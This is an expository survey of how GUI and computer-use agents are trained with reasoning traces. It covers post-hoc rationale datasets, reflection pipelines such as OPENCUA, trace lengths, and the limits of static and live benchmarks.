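# Reasoning traces as training supervision for GUI and computer-use agents

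## How GUI agents are trained, and what a reasoning trace adds

A GUI agent is an AI model that operates a graphical user interface. It receives an image of the screen and outputs a tap, click, scroll or text to type, which ordinary software then carries out on the phone or computer. Agents that operate desktop computers are usually called computer-use agents. Developers start with a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text, and train it further on recordings of people or other agents completing tasks, such as booking a flight or editing a spreadsheet.

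A recording contains the screens and actions but not the reasons for the actions, so many developers now add a written explanation before each action. This explanation is called a reasoning trace, a thought, an inner monologue or a chain of thought. After training, the agent writes its own trace each time it acts.

An agent trained on reasoning traces could perform its tasks better and produce traces that agree with the actions that follow, even if the traces had no part in producing those actions. Task performance, agreement, and the trace's effect on the action are therefore separate questions, with different evidence for each.

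### One step of one task

*OPENCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an open collection of data, tools and models for desktop agents, includes the task of inserting a table with 5 rows and 2 columns in the slide called "Features". This takes the agent several steps. At each step, it receives the instruction, the earlier screens and actions, and the current screenshot, and returns one action, made up of an operation and its arguments.

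Suppose the right slide is already open and the sensible next step is to open the Insert menu. The training example for this step pairs those inputs with the output *click(212, 48)* (the coordinates are made up). The model has only this pair to learn from, and the pair doesn't label the item at that position as a menu or connect the menu with tables.

With a reasoning trace, the agent might output this text before the same click: "The Features slide is open and has no table yet. Tables are under Insert, so I will open that menu and look for the table option." The trace adds a description of the screen, the progress so far, a short plan and the name of the target. Software executes the click and takes a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the agent issues a closing action that declares success or failure. The whole record, from instruction to closing action, is called a trajectory.

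### The training objective

*GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to train small open agents, gives the standard formal version. The instruction is ℓ, the screenshot at step t is oₜ, and the action at that step is aₜ. The history is hₜ = (o₀, a₀, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), and the context for the step is xₜ = (ℓ, hₜ, oₜ). An agent without traces is a probability distribution over actions, p(aₜ | xₜ).

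The model's input includes the history because a screenshot shows only part of the computer's state. It doesn't show the clipboard, for example, or a file in a closed folder. This kind of problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process. Full histories get long, so developers compress them. By default, Wang and colleagues give the model three screenshots and a short line of text for each earlier action.

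Adding a trace cₜ changes what the model has to output. The target becomes one sequence, [c; a], with the trace first and the action after it. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given outputs token by token, minimises the negative log-likelihood of that sequence, averaged over every step of every trajectory:

L = −E[ log p(c, a | x) ]

By the chain rule of probability, the quantity inside splits in two:

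log p(c, a | x) = log p(c | x) + log p(a | x, c)

The model learns to write the trace from the context, and to choose the action from both. Direct-action training omits the trace and maximizes log p(a | x), the log-probability of the action a given the context x.

During training, the model predicts each action after reading the trace in the data, but in use it reads its own trace, including any mistakes. Both terms in the formula are sums over tokens, so a 200-token trace contributes far more to the total than a 12-token click unless the developer reweights them. The objective also doesn't force the action to depend on the trace. If the screenshot and instruction are enough to predict the click, the model can learn to predict it from them alone and learn to write the trace separately.

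Many developers follow SFT with reinforcement learning (RL), where the model makes its own attempts and a reward scores them.

### Why recordings hold no reasons

Wang and colleagues built a tool that runs in the background on an annotator's own computer and records video of the screen, mouse and keyboard signals, and the accessibility tree, a structured list of on-screen elements used by programs such as screen readers. One task can produce thousands of low-level events. The pipeline merges these into a short list of actions (for instance, consecutive key presses become one piece of typed text) and pairs each action with a video frame from just before it. For clicks, it uses a frame from before the mouse began to move, because a cursor already resting on the button would reveal where to click.

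The result is a clean series of screens and actions that doesn't include the person's purpose. Someone who opens the Insert menu may want a table or a picture, or may have meant to open the menu next to it. This dataset may contain such mistakes, since Wang and colleagues did not require flawless demonstrations, and a mistaken click looks the same in the log as a correct one.

In *UI-TARS*, which describes an agent from ByteDance, Qin, Ye and colleagues (2025) say that people have rarely recorded the expert knowledge behind a workflow in a form that a model can learn from. Training on screens and actions alone can also produce a weak agent. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on about 27,000 trajectories without reasoning, it completed 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test on live desktops. This result motivated them to add the missing reasoning to the trajectories.

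### Where the format came from

The practice began with text-only language models. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google introduced chain-of-thought prompting. They put a few worked examples with intermediate steps in the prompt, and large models then wrote out their own steps and solved more arithmetic and reasoning problems. Later that year, Shunyu Yao and colleagues extended the idea to models that act. In their method, ReAct, the model writes a thought, issues an action such as a search, reads the result and writes the next thought. Today's GUI agents follow the same order of thought, action and new observation.

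ReAct was mainly a way of prompting a general model. Qin and colleagues place it in a period of "agent frameworks", when engineers wrapped a commercial model in hand-written prompts and workflows. The next generation, which they call native agents, replaced this setup with a single trained model. That model had to learn from its training data what the prompts used to supply, including the habit of thinking before acting.

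Early phone datasets contained little written reasoning. Android in the Wild, a large 2023 collection of phone recordings, has none. Android in the Zoo, from 2024, was among the first to add it, and Wang and colleagues list it at 1,987 tasks with short monologues. AndroidControl, from the same year, has a brief text for each step, which Yang and colleagues measured at 11 tokens on average. That is about enough to describe an action, such as "click the Insert menu", without giving a reason for it. Yang and colleagues also measured longer traces in later datasets, with averages of 56 to 85 tokens per step in the Aguvis training data, depending on the version, and 210 in the *GUI-Libra* data.

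GUI agents are now commonly trained to think before acting. Yang and colleagues compared eleven earlier training recipes, and eight of them include reasoning. Two of the three without it train models only to locate things on the screen. *LLaDA-UI* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) likewise omits reasoning when the task is only to locate something. Its multi-step navigation examples all have a tagged block of thinking followed by a tagged action, while its location examples have only the point as the answer. It keeps this format even though its model is a diffusion model, which fills in blocks of text in parallel rather than writing strictly from left to right.

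### Grounding and planning

Grounding and planning are separate skills. Grounding means finding the place on the screen that a description refers to, usually as pixel coordinates. Planning means choosing the next action in a task of several steps, including noticing and correcting mistakes. Yang and colleagues treat grounding as a special case of a low-level task, which takes a single action, such as "click the confirm button". A high-level task, such as buying a textbook, takes a whole trajectory of actions.

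Either skill can fail while the other works. In the slide example, the agent may correctly decide to open the Insert menu but click forty pixels too far to the right, on Format, which is a grounding failure. Or suppose the table dialog opens with 5 columns and 2 rows already filled in, the reverse of what the task requires. An agent that notices only a 5 and a 2 and clicks OK will insert the wrong table, even though it clicked the right place.

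Wang and colleagues found that models with similar grounding accuracy can differ widely in how often they complete tasks. On a grounding test built from desktop screens, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a general vision-language model, scored 46.5%, and OpenCUA-Qwen2-7B, a smaller model that they fine-tuned on trajectories with reasoning, scored 45.7%. On complete OSWorld tasks, the smaller model succeeded 23.0% of the time and the larger one less than 4%. Planning probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the fine-tuned model had also been trained on the same kinds of desktop and in the same action format.

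### Static and interactive benchmarks

Benchmarks for GUI agents are of two kinds, and a training method can look good on one and poor on the other. A static benchmark shows the model a fixed screen and compares its answer with a stored one:

- ScreenSpot tests grounding alone, with a screenshot and a short description of the target. ScreenSpot-V2 covers phone, desktop and web screens, and ScreenSpot-Pro covers high-resolution professional software.
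- AndroidControl tests the choice of action on phones, using recordings of about 15,000 tasks, and can give the model either the overall goal alone or an added instruction for the step.
- Multimodal-Mind2Web does the same for websites, with screenshots from recorded browsing tasks.

An interactive benchmark runs the agent in a live environment and scores whether it finished the task. AndroidWorld uses an emulated Android phone. OSWorld uses a desktop computer and has 369 tasks, each with its own setup and checking script. OSWorld-Verified is a repaired version of the same tasks.

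Static tests need few resources and are repeatable, but they can mark a good action wrong when a screen allows more than one. In one OSWorld task, the agent must reopen the last closed browser tab. Wang and colleagues saw their agent do this sometimes by pressing Ctrl+Shift+T, which takes one step, and sometimes by going through the history menu, which takes many. A static test based on a recording of someone using the menu would mark the shortcut wrong. It would then show the next recorded screen, with the menu open, whatever the agent had done, so the agent would never see the results of its own choice or have to fix its own mistakes. Static tests are therefore a weak measure of planning, which consists largely of making such choices and fixing mistakes.

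Training can have the same flaw, because step-by-step RL often rewards the model for matching the recorded action and so penalises valid alternatives. Yang and colleagues call this problem partial verifiability, and found that it makes static scores a poor predictor of live success during RL. One remedy is to store several acceptable actions for each step. Wang and colleagues built a static test this way, and it ranked models in broadly the same order as the live benchmark.

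Live tests have errors too. Qian (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, audited 150 runs that five web, enterprise and desktop benchmarks had scored as failures, and found that 15.3% of those verdicts were wrong. Mostly the checker had rejected a valid result; in the other cases the task itself was broken. Chance also has a large effect on which tasks an agent solves. Wang and colleagues ran one agent 16 times on OSWorld with random sampling switched off and only trivial differences in the starting state, such as the system date. A single run solved about 20% of the tasks, but almost 39% were solved in at least one of the 16 runs. A gain of two or three points from a new kind of trace, measured in one run, is therefore weak evidence that the trace helps.

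### Where agents stand at the end of 2026

Scores on the original desktop tasks have risen quickly. In January 2025, Qin and colleagues reported that their largest model scored 24.6% on OSWorld and 46.6% on AndroidWorld, ahead of the commercial systems they compared it with. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, shows that by August 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% on OSWorld-Verified working from the screen alone, and the best system of any type had reached 90.2%.

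Those tasks are short, taking a person a median of about two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) introduces 108 longer workflows with a median of about 1.6 hours, such as filing an expense claim from noisy receipts while new emails arrive. The benchmark scores the final state of the computer, so any valid route counts. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, fully completed 20.6% of these workflows.

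That number has already changed. Steel.dev, which tracks published results, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7% full completion and 77.9% with partial credit, though Anthropic used modified tasks and grading. It also lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 72.6% with partial credit on a subset of the tasks. Both companies released newer models in November 2026, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists computer use among the improvements.

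The strongest agents now fail mostly at planning. In *OSWorld 2.0*, they handled individual actions well but dropped constraints, missed information that arrived midway and skipped checks. They spent under 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own errors. Qian likewise found more failures of planning and verification than of grounding. Agents still make click mistakes, though. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026), which scores agents on more than 2,800 subgoals within desktop tasks, lists these among models' notable failures.

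The companies with the best agents keep their training methods private, so most of the public evidence on reasoning traces comes from smaller, open models of roughly 3 to 72 billion parameters. These models have more room to improve. The largest *OPENCUA* model, at the top of that range, still misses about four targets in ten on ScreenSpot-Pro.

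## Rationales written after the action is known

A common way to add the missing reasons to a recording is to show a model what the person did and ask it for a thought that could have led to that action. The result is a post-hoc rationale, a reasoning trace written by someone or something that already knows the action. People can write these rationales, but in large datasets a language model almost always does. The training example places the rationale before the action, as if it had been written first.

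Let x again be the context for a step, and let a* be the recorded action. The writer draws a post-hoc rationale c from q(c | x, a*), where q is the writer's probability distribution over texts. The writer draws a sampled thought from q(c | x) instead, without seeing the recorded action. It then chooses its own action, and the developer keeps the text if that action is right.

In the slide example, a writer that sees only the context might suggest opening the Insert menu or clicking a table icon in the middle of the empty slide. A writer that also sees *click(212, 48)* has to give a reason for opening the Insert menu. If the person had clicked Format by mistake, the writer would have to justify that instead.

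With an ideal writer, the two methods would produce the same texts. Bayes' rule gives

q(c | x, a*) ∝ q(c | x) · q(a* | x, c)

The first factor on the right is how likely the thought is in that context, and the second is how likely it is to lead to the recorded action. Sampling thoughts from the context alone and discarding those that lead to a different action yields exactly this distribution. But a model asked to explain a click produces text that resembles an explanation, and nothing makes it take into account how likely that thought was before the click was known. For example, it may name the right menu immediately on a screen where a sensible user would have looked around first.

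Many pipelines also give the writer the next screenshot, which no agent has when it acts. This can help the writer explain the action. For example, a person who clicks an unlabelled icon usually knows what it does, but the writer may find out only by seeing what opened. The screenshot can also introduce facts into the trace that nobody could have known before the action.

### The first datasets, in 2024

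*Android in the Zoo* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) added text to 18,643 pairs of a screen and an action, from 2,504 tasks in the Android in the Wild phone recordings. The researchers had to clean the recordings first. Of 15 recordings labelled as checking Spotify's settings, 13 never opened Spotify. Ten annotators reviewed 7,180 recordings and found 5,147 that completed their task, and the researchers kept one for each distinct instruction.

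GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, then wrote four texts for each step. It had different information for each one:

- For the screen description, it saw only the screenshot and summarised it in under five sentences.
- For the "action think" text, it saw the task, the earlier actions, the screenshot and the screen description. It estimated the progress so far in one sentence, then used two more to pick out relevant details and list possible actions.
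- For the action description, it saw the task and the recorded action, with a blue cross on the screenshot at the point of the click, and named the element there.
- For the action result, it saw the recorded action and the screenshots before and after it, and explained in at most two sentences what the action achieved and why it helped.

GPT-4V therefore first wrote the thinking text from the context alone. Three experts then checked the thinking, description and result against the recorded action. Where they found a mismatch, they corrected the description by hand and had GPT-4V rewrite the thinking and result from the corrected description. As a result, the dataset mixes thoughts written from the context alone with replacements written after the action was known.

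Zhang and colleagues also tested the texts on a small agent of about one billion parameters. Without any added text, the agent matched the recorded action at 34.5% of steps. It matched 32.7% when it learned to write the thinking text before acting, with no other help, and 48.4% when it instead received a description of the previous action's result as input. That description was the most useful text for this agent. It may have helped so much because the agent read screenshots at only 224 by 224 pixels.

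*ReAct Meets ActRe* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) used post-hoc rationales to create new attempts at a task. The experiments used two text-only environments: AlfWorld, a game about household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The agent followed the ReAct order of observation, reason and action. When it failed a training task, it tried again with randomly sampled actions at some steps. These actions came without reasons, so a second model, prompted to act as "ActRe", wrote a reason after seeing the observation and the action. The researchers then moved the reason in front of the action, and the first agent continued from there as if it had chosen the action itself.

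The researchers kept only the composed attempts that the environment reported as successful at the end of the task. In AlfWorld, their collection held a successful attempt for 82% of the training tasks at the start and 99% after one round of exploration. This filter tests the sequence of actions as a whole, not the reasons given for them. If a random step was useless but harmless, the attempt could still succeed, and the data would contain a purposeful-sounding reason for a useless step. Qin and colleagues cite this work in *UI-TARS*, which is one link between these text-only agents and later GUI agents.

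By the end of 2024, researchers were applying post-hoc annotation to far more steps. In *Aguvis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a large training collection for phones and websites, whose multi-step part has about 300,000 steps from 35,000 trajectories. *GUI-Libra*, by Yang and colleagues, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o generated the reasoning. The model received the instruction, the previous actions and the current action, and returned a brief thought and a one-sentence description of the action.

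Xu and colleagues examined a sample of these texts. In 86.7% of cases, the reasoning fitted both the recorded action and the overall goal. In 5.5%, GPT-4o gave the wrong purpose for a sensible action. The remaining 7.8% went wrong because of noise in the recordings, such as an action that the task didn't need. Such an action had no true connection to the goal, so a better model could not have fixed these cases without rejecting the action.

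### Reconstructing a person's thoughts

He, Jin and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use*, started from a much smaller set of recordings and gave the writer more detailed instructions. Two annotators recorded 312 tasks on their own Windows computers in one day, at about three minutes each. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet then worked through each recording from the first step to the last, in a stage that the researchers call thought completion. At every step, it received:

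- the task, and up to 50 earlier steps with the thoughts it had already written for them
- the recorded action, and the name of the clicked element if there was one
- the screenshot from the moment before the action, with red marks at the position of the click or drag

Claude had to write a natural first-person narrative of what the person was thinking. It had to describe the screen, judge whether the previous action had worked and assess progress towards the goal. The instructions listed typical failures to look for, such as a click on an empty space, a single click where the program needed a double click, and text typed into an inactive box. Each thought became part of the history for the next one, so the thoughts in a trajectory could build on one another, but an early error could also carry over into later thoughts.

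Because Claude already knew the action when it wrote each rationale, it had to follow two rules. It could not mention the red marks, which were not on the person's screen, and it had to write as if in real time. These rules can keep obvious giveaways out of the text, but Claude's knowledge of the action still affects what it picks out on the screen. On a crowded toolbar, it can describe the one relevant button and ignore the thirty others that a person would have had to rule out.

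The quality checks were made on the recordings, before Claude wrote any thoughts. Annotators could discard a poor recording or reword the task to fit what they had done, and automatic filters removed faulty steps. Because people are good at using computers, He and colleagues considered further checks of the trajectories unnecessary.

They also generated thoughts without giving Claude an action to explain. For each step, Claude received the task, the screenshot and the history, and proposed nine alternative pairs of a thought and an action. The researchers trained on these pairs without executing the actions. Training on only the human actions and their reconstructed thoughts improved the base model's success rate on their 141-task Windows benchmark by 15% in relative terms. Adding the nine alternatives increased the improvement to 141%, from the base model's 14.9% to 36.0%.

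The first improvement is only about three more tasks out of 141, which chance could produce. The second is large, but it doesn't show that thoughts written without the recorded action are better. The larger dataset had ten times as many examples and contained actions Claude chose as well as its thoughts. Claude scored 32.6% on the same benchmark, so the model may mainly have learned to act like a stronger agent.

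### Explaining actions recovered from video

Recording people at work limits the size of a dataset, so other researchers turned to tutorial videos. A video shows the screen but has no log of clicks and keystrokes, so the developer has to reconstruct both the action and the reason for it. *VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) did this for 39,000 YouTube videos and obtained 1.52 million steps.

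Their pipeline has three stages. First, a vision-language model finds the moments at which something happens and labels each as a click, drag, scroll, key press or piece of typing. The researchers trained it on 154 hours of *OPENCUA* recordings, where the logs supply the right answers. Next, a second model watches the short clip around each event and works out the details, such as the coordinates of a click or the text that the person typed. Finally, GPT-5 writes the reasoning. For each action it receives:

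- the type of action and its details
- the screenshot immediately before the action and, if there is one, the screenshot immediately after it
- a transcript of the speech from the 60 seconds before the action, during the action, and in the 60 seconds after it

GPT-5 can also receive a short summary of what happened from an automatic validator. Lu and colleagues describe the job as "conditional paraphrasing". GPT-5 returns a short description of the action and a thought of 4 to 8 sentences, written in the first person as if by the person in the video. The thought has to give the aim and the reason to act now, draw on the speech, break the step into its smallest parts, and include what to check or do next. If the speech and the pictures conflict, GPT-5 should rely on the pictures. It must not mention the transcript or the frames.

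The presenter's speech is valuable because it is often the only direct evidence of an action's purpose. A presenter who says "now we need a table here" gives a reason that an ordinary recording lacks. Presenters often explain a click just after making it, so the transcript after the action can contain the best explanation, but it can also describe later steps.

This format explicitly includes hindsight. When both screenshots exist, GPT-5 must briefly summarize what changed between them, a kind of content that He et al. forbade. An agent trained on these thoughts learns to describe the effect of a click before making it. That might teach it to predict what the software will do, which is useful for planning, but it might also teach it to state an expected result as fact before the click happens.

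The recovered actions contain many errors, which carry over into the thoughts. On a test set with known answers, 88% of the events the first model detected were real, and it found 70% of all events. It found only 8% of key presses, its worst result, so keyboard shortcuts are largely missing from the data. Reviewers checked the second model on 500 actions from unfamiliar videos and judged the details right for 65.8% of them, with rates of 71% for clicks and 36% for key presses. If the overall rate held for the whole dataset, about 520,000 of the 1.52 million steps would contain a wrong detail.

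GPT-5 had to explain these steps too, and was instructed to avoid hedging. It may have been able to see some of the errors in the screenshots, but it was only allowed to output an explanation. Lu and colleagues don't report checking the thoughts for accuracy. Adding the video data to training raised success on OSWorld-Verified from 9.3% to 15.8%, which shows that noisy data can still be useful. The comparison added the screens, actions and thoughts together, so it doesn't show how much the thoughts contributed.

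A newer pipeline, described in *T2T Technical Report* (Xie, Fei and colleagues, 2026), combines the last two stages. It gives GPT-5.5 sharp images from before and after each likely action, along with a low-resolution view of the surrounding video. In a single response, the model identifies what the person did and writes a first-person thought of one or two sentences. The model is therefore explaining an action it identified itself, and it can see footage from later in the task while doing so.

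The pipeline produced more than a million training samples without human annotation. It checks where each click landed more strictly than *VideoAgentTrek* does, and discards the coordinates if it can't confirm that the target is visible on the chosen screenshot. Xie and colleagues reuse some of these rejected steps to teach the agent to abstain when a target is missing.

### When the instruction comes last

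Some pipelines in 2026 let software explore an app, record what happens, and then invent a task that the recorded actions would have completed. In *Learning with Challenges* (2026), which generates data for phone agents, a model receives the name of the app, one action, the element it touched, and the screenshots before and after. The model must write one short thought that is consistent with the action and that a good agent could have had before acting. In a separate prompt, a model then writes the user's overall instruction from the list of actions and thoughts.

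An agent in use receives an instruction, writes a thought and then acts. This pipeline reverses that order, starting with the actions, then adding the thoughts and finally the instruction. This guarantees that the instruction fits the actions, which is hard to achieve when the tasks are written first. But the writer of each thought has to guess the purpose from a single step. If the action opens a settings page, the writer can infer that the user wants to change a setting, but not which one unless the screen shows it.

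*HATS* (2026) gives the model the whole recording at once. The model compares the screenshots before and after each action, writes an instruction for the step, and adds an analysis of what the user probably intended or might do next. It also selects the steps that belong together and writes a task for those steps alone. Seeing the whole recording gives the model more evidence of the user's purpose, and selecting steps lets it drop stray actions that it would otherwise have to justify.

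A fixed procedure can also write the rationales, without a language model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ToolTok*, train an agent to reach a target by moving the cursor in steps of 500, 150 or 30 pixels. They start with screenshots where the target's position is known, compute a short path to it, and use a fixed procedure to generate a reasoning chain for every move. The annotation is entirely post hoc, since the moves are known before any of the text is written. In this narrow case the text can still give the real reason for each move, because the distance to the target determined it.

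### How long the traces are

The table sets the average trace lengths that Yang and colleagues measured, all with the same tokenizer, beside the size of each dataset:

| Dataset | Reasoning tokens per step | Steps | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal-Mind2Web | 0 | 8,000 | 1,000 |
| AndroidControl | 11 | 75,000 | 14,000 |
| GUI-Net-1M | 37 | 4 million | 1 million |
| Aguvis, shorter version | 56 | 300,000 | 35,000 |
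| Aguvis, longer version | 85 | 300,000 | 35,000 |
| GUI-Libra-81K | 210 | 81,000 | 9,000 |

Most of the thinking texts in *Android in the Zoo* are 30 to 70 words long, roughly the same range as in Aguvis. *VideoAgentTrek* uses 4 to 8 sentences, which would be about 60 to 200 words at ordinary sentence lengths.

Much of the difference comes from what the developer asked for. The Aguvis prompt asked for a brief thought, and GPT-4o wrote one. For GUI-Libra-81K, Yang and colleagues wrote guidelines that call for a description of the screen, reflection on earlier steps and a plan. They also compared GPT-4o with o4-mini and GPT-4.1 and found that the models wrote substantially different reasoning for the same kind of data. A model told to write at least four sentences will do so even when the step is only pressing OK, so the length of a trace is a poor guide to how much thought the step required.

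A dataset with longer traces can still contain less reasoning text in total. Multiplying the average trace length by the number of steps gives about 17 million reasoning tokens for GUI-Libra-81K, 25 million for the longer version of Aguvis and 148 million for GUI-Net-1M. A developer with a fixed budget can pay for a few long explanations or many short ones.

### Why the method spread

Post-hoc annotation needs about one model call per step and no access to the original software. This matters most for old recordings and videos, where nobody can restore the computer to its earlier state and try a different action. Developers can also benefit from better general models by using them to annotate the same recordings again. The models that write the rationales in these pipelines went from GPT-4V to GPT-5.5 in under three years.

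The method's other advantage is that it gives every step a trace meant to end in the recorded action. Traces sampled from the context alone may end in a different one. In a pilot test by Zhang and colleagues on 50 recordings, GPT-4V with their best prompts predicted the recorded action at 71% to 74% of steps. Some of the misses may have been valid alternatives, but a developer who keeps only matching thoughts would still lose those steps. Their tasks average 7.5 steps, so if the misses were independent, only about one trajectory in ten would keep all its steps.

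The steps lost would also be the ones an agent has most to learn from, because a model is most likely to miss the recorded action where the task is hard or the software is unusual. A writer that can see the recorded action produces some rationale for all of these steps.

Developers can recover some of these steps by asking the model for several guesses. *ANCHOR* (2026) uses this approach to fill in missing reasoning. The model sees the task, a summary of earlier actions and the screenshots up to the current one, but not the recorded action. It proposes several different next actions, each with one or two sentences of reasoning. This requires generating more text per step, and the recorded action may still not be among the proposals.

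Writing the rationale after the action is known guarantees that the two agree, even when the action is a mistake. The slip onto the Format menu, the unneeded tap in an Aguvis recording and the misread click in a YouTube video all receive a fluent reason. *GUI-Libra* (Yang et al.) therefore relaxes the requirement. It shows the model writing the rationale the recorded action as a reference, lets it choose a different action if it can justify the change, and filters out mismatches afterwards. In data made the usual way, the trace matches the action because of how the developer produced the text, and critics argue that such text can mislead readers about what drives an agent's choices.

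## Long traces that record mistakes and corrections

Wang and colleagues designed the *OPENCUA* pipeline to use the mistakes in recordings instead of explaining them away. A model judges whether each action worked, and the trace for the next step can then mention a mistake and correct it. This content, called reflection, is one reason the *OPENCUA* traces are so long.

### Reflection, description and planning

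Reflection means comparing the screen before an action with the screen after it, judging whether the action worked, and changing the plan if it didn't. In the slide example, suppose the agent aims for the Insert menu but clicks Format. Its next trace could contain any of these sentences:

- "The Format menu is open" is description. The agent needs only the current screenshot to write it.
- "Tables are under Insert, so I need that menu" is planning, which also depends on the task.
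- "I aimed for Insert but opened Format, so I will close this menu and click further left" is reflection. For this, the agent also needs the previous screen and the purpose of the previous click.

The agent has all of this information before its next action, so a reflective trace can be written without hindsight. The thoughts in *VideoAgentTrek*, by contrast, can describe the effect of a click before the click happens.

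Qin and colleagues also asked for reflection when they used a model to annotate recordings for *UI-TARS*. Their prompt listed five patterns of reasoning: reflection, splitting up the task, keeping to the overall goal, recognising completed stages, and trial and error.

### The AgentNet recordings

The released version of AgentNet, a dataset by Wang and colleagues, has 22,625 tasks averaging 18.6 steps each. About 12,000 come from Windows, and roughly 5,000 each from macOS and Ubuntu. Annotators chose their own tasks, limited to a list of about 200 applications and websites. The researchers asked for more than 15 steps per task and rejected tasks with fewer than five. The recordings took six months and cost about $20,000, and generating the reasoning cost a further $0.60 per task.

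Wang and colleagues accepted recordings with wrong steps. They argue that the flawless demonstrations that earlier projects required limit an agent's ability to notice and repair errors. Reviewers still checked every task, but graded it on goal clarity, diversity and complexity.

The pipeline merges the raw events into actions. It keeps mouse movements only as the start and end points of clicks and drags, combines successive turns of the scroll wheel into one scroll with a total distance, and records Ctrl and C pressed together as a single shortcut.

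For each click, the software searches back from the start of the mouse movement and uses the last visually distinct frame as the screenshot. If the screenshot showed the cursor already on the target, a model could learn to click wherever the cursor is, which would not help when it has to move the cursor itself. The software also adds a final screenshot and a closing action at the end of each recording.

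### Reflector, generator and summariser

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet then processes the recordings in three roles. As the reflector, it compares the screenshots before and after each action. It also checks the action's code and the text written for that step, and whether the two agree. If the step is wrong or redundant, the reflector explains why, and the pipeline leaves it out of the training targets. If the step is correct, the reflector describes what changed on the screen.

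Claude acts as the generator and writes the trace from the task, the screenshots, the earlier actions, the reflector's earlier comments and the code of the recorded action. The generator works in a loop with the reflector, which checks the text.

The code for a click contains little more than two numbers, such as x=0.157 and y=0.1229, which are fractions of the screen's width and height. On the 4K screens in some recordings, these numbers may point to one small icon in a crowded toolbar. The generator therefore also receives a red marker at that position and an enlarged crop of the surrounding area, which makes small icons and labels readable. These aids help it name the right target, but they don't show why the person clicked there.

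As the summariser, Claude rewrites vague task descriptions to match what the person did. It also scores each trajectory for efficiency, difficulty and fit with the goal.

The reflector's verdicts change the training objective. Let mₜ be 0 if the reflector judged step t wrong or redundant, and 1 otherwise. With cₜ as the trace, aₜ as the action and xₜ as the context, the loss for a trajectory is

L = −Σₜ mₜ · log p(cₜ, aₜ | xₜ)

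Suppose the annotator clicks Format by mistake at step 4 and closes the menu at step 5. Step 4 has m₄ = 0, so the model doesn't learn to make that click. But the click is still part of the history in x₅, and the trace for step 5 can record that the wrong menu opened, so the model learns what to do after the mistake.

This works only if the reflector catches the mistake. If it doesn't, the generator writes a justification for clicking Format, and the click becomes a training target.

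Comparing two screenshots is hard because sometimes the only sign of success is that the text cursor has moved by a few pixels, and sometimes one click changes many parts of a page. In *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026) examined an agent that uses a separate reflector while it works. They traced 61 of its 223 failed runs on OSWorld-Verified to wrong judgments by the reflector, including 43 in which it had misread what changed on the screen.

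Ma and colleagues split the reflector's job into two model calls. Before the first call, software compares the screenshots pixel by pixel and draws boxes around the changed regions. The model then describes those changes. It is given the location of the click but not its purpose. In the second call, the model is given the purpose and judges whether the click worked.

Averaged over four models with three runs each, this raised success by 5.94 percentage points on OSWorld-Verified. On WindowsAgentArena, a test of 154 Windows tasks, the gain was 4.95 points. The method requires no training, but it adds about 15% to the time per task. Telling the model the purpose of the click at the first stage lowered the score by 1.38 points. The drop is small, but it is consistent with the worry that a model told what should have happened may report that it happened even when it didn't. The *OPENCUA* reflector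 could have the same problem, since it checks text that already states the purpose of the action.

### Three levels of text

The generator outputs an observation of the screen, a thought, and a one-sentence description of the action. Wang and colleagues combine these into three levels, each ending with the code. L1 includes only the action description, L2 adds the thought, and L3 adds the observation.

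One AgentNet task is to open a document, look up the first word of its second paragraph on Wikipedia, and add the description as a footnote. After four steps, the person has copied the word, "Travelers", and switched to a browser tab with an old Google search for "gpt". The table condenses the text for the fifth step:

| Level | What it adds | The fifth step, condensed |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Action | Click the Google search box that contains "gpt", ready for a new search. |
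| L2 | Thought | The search tab has opened, but the box contains "gpt" instead of "Travelers". I have opened the document and copied the word. I still need to clear the box, look up the word and add the footnote. Clicking should put the cursor in the box. |
| L3 | Observation | This is a page of Google results for "gpt", with links about GPT-4 and ChatGPT, a list of related questions, and filters for images and news. The document is open in another tab. |

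In the original, the action description has 19 words, the thought about 300 and the observation about 160. Only the opening of the thought is reflection. Most of the rest lists what the person has done and still has to do, and the end predicts the result of the click. Almost nothing in the observation is useful for choosing the click, and Wang and colleagues found that such irrelevant detail can mislead the agent.

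The model is trained on all three levels, with different instructions for each, so a developer can choose the level by changing the prompt. L1 connects a short description directly to the click, while L2 teaches the model to get from the task to that description. The agent runs with L2, which performed best in the paper's tests.

### What the agent keeps from earlier steps

The agent writes a long thought at every step but doesn't receive its old thoughts as input. Instead, it receives a short line of text (L1) for each earlier action. Wang and colleagues tested a history with full L2 thoughts and found no benefit. They suspect that false statements in old thoughts distract the model. Increasing the number of screenshots from three to five brought little improvement and added about 3,000 tokens.

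Each new thought lists the completed steps, which partly makes up for the missing text. But the generator could read the reflector's earlier comments when it wrote the thoughts in the training data, so those thoughts could mention something the agent cannot know from its own history.

Some mistakes can also disappear from the history. If the agent tries to click Insert but hits Format, its L1 line still reads "Click the Insert menu". The screenshot shows the mistake, but the agent stops receiving that screenshot a few steps later. Its history then shows a successful click on Insert.

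Wang and colleagues describe an OSWorld run in which the agent recovered from a mistake while installing a Chrome extension from the desktop. By the fourth step, it had reached the right settings page, where turning on Developer mode would have revealed the button it needed. Instead, it followed a link to the Chrome Web Store and then clicked "Sign In". At the sixth step, it decided that signing in might be unnecessary and went back. It returned to the settings page, found the Developer mode switch and completed the task at step 15.

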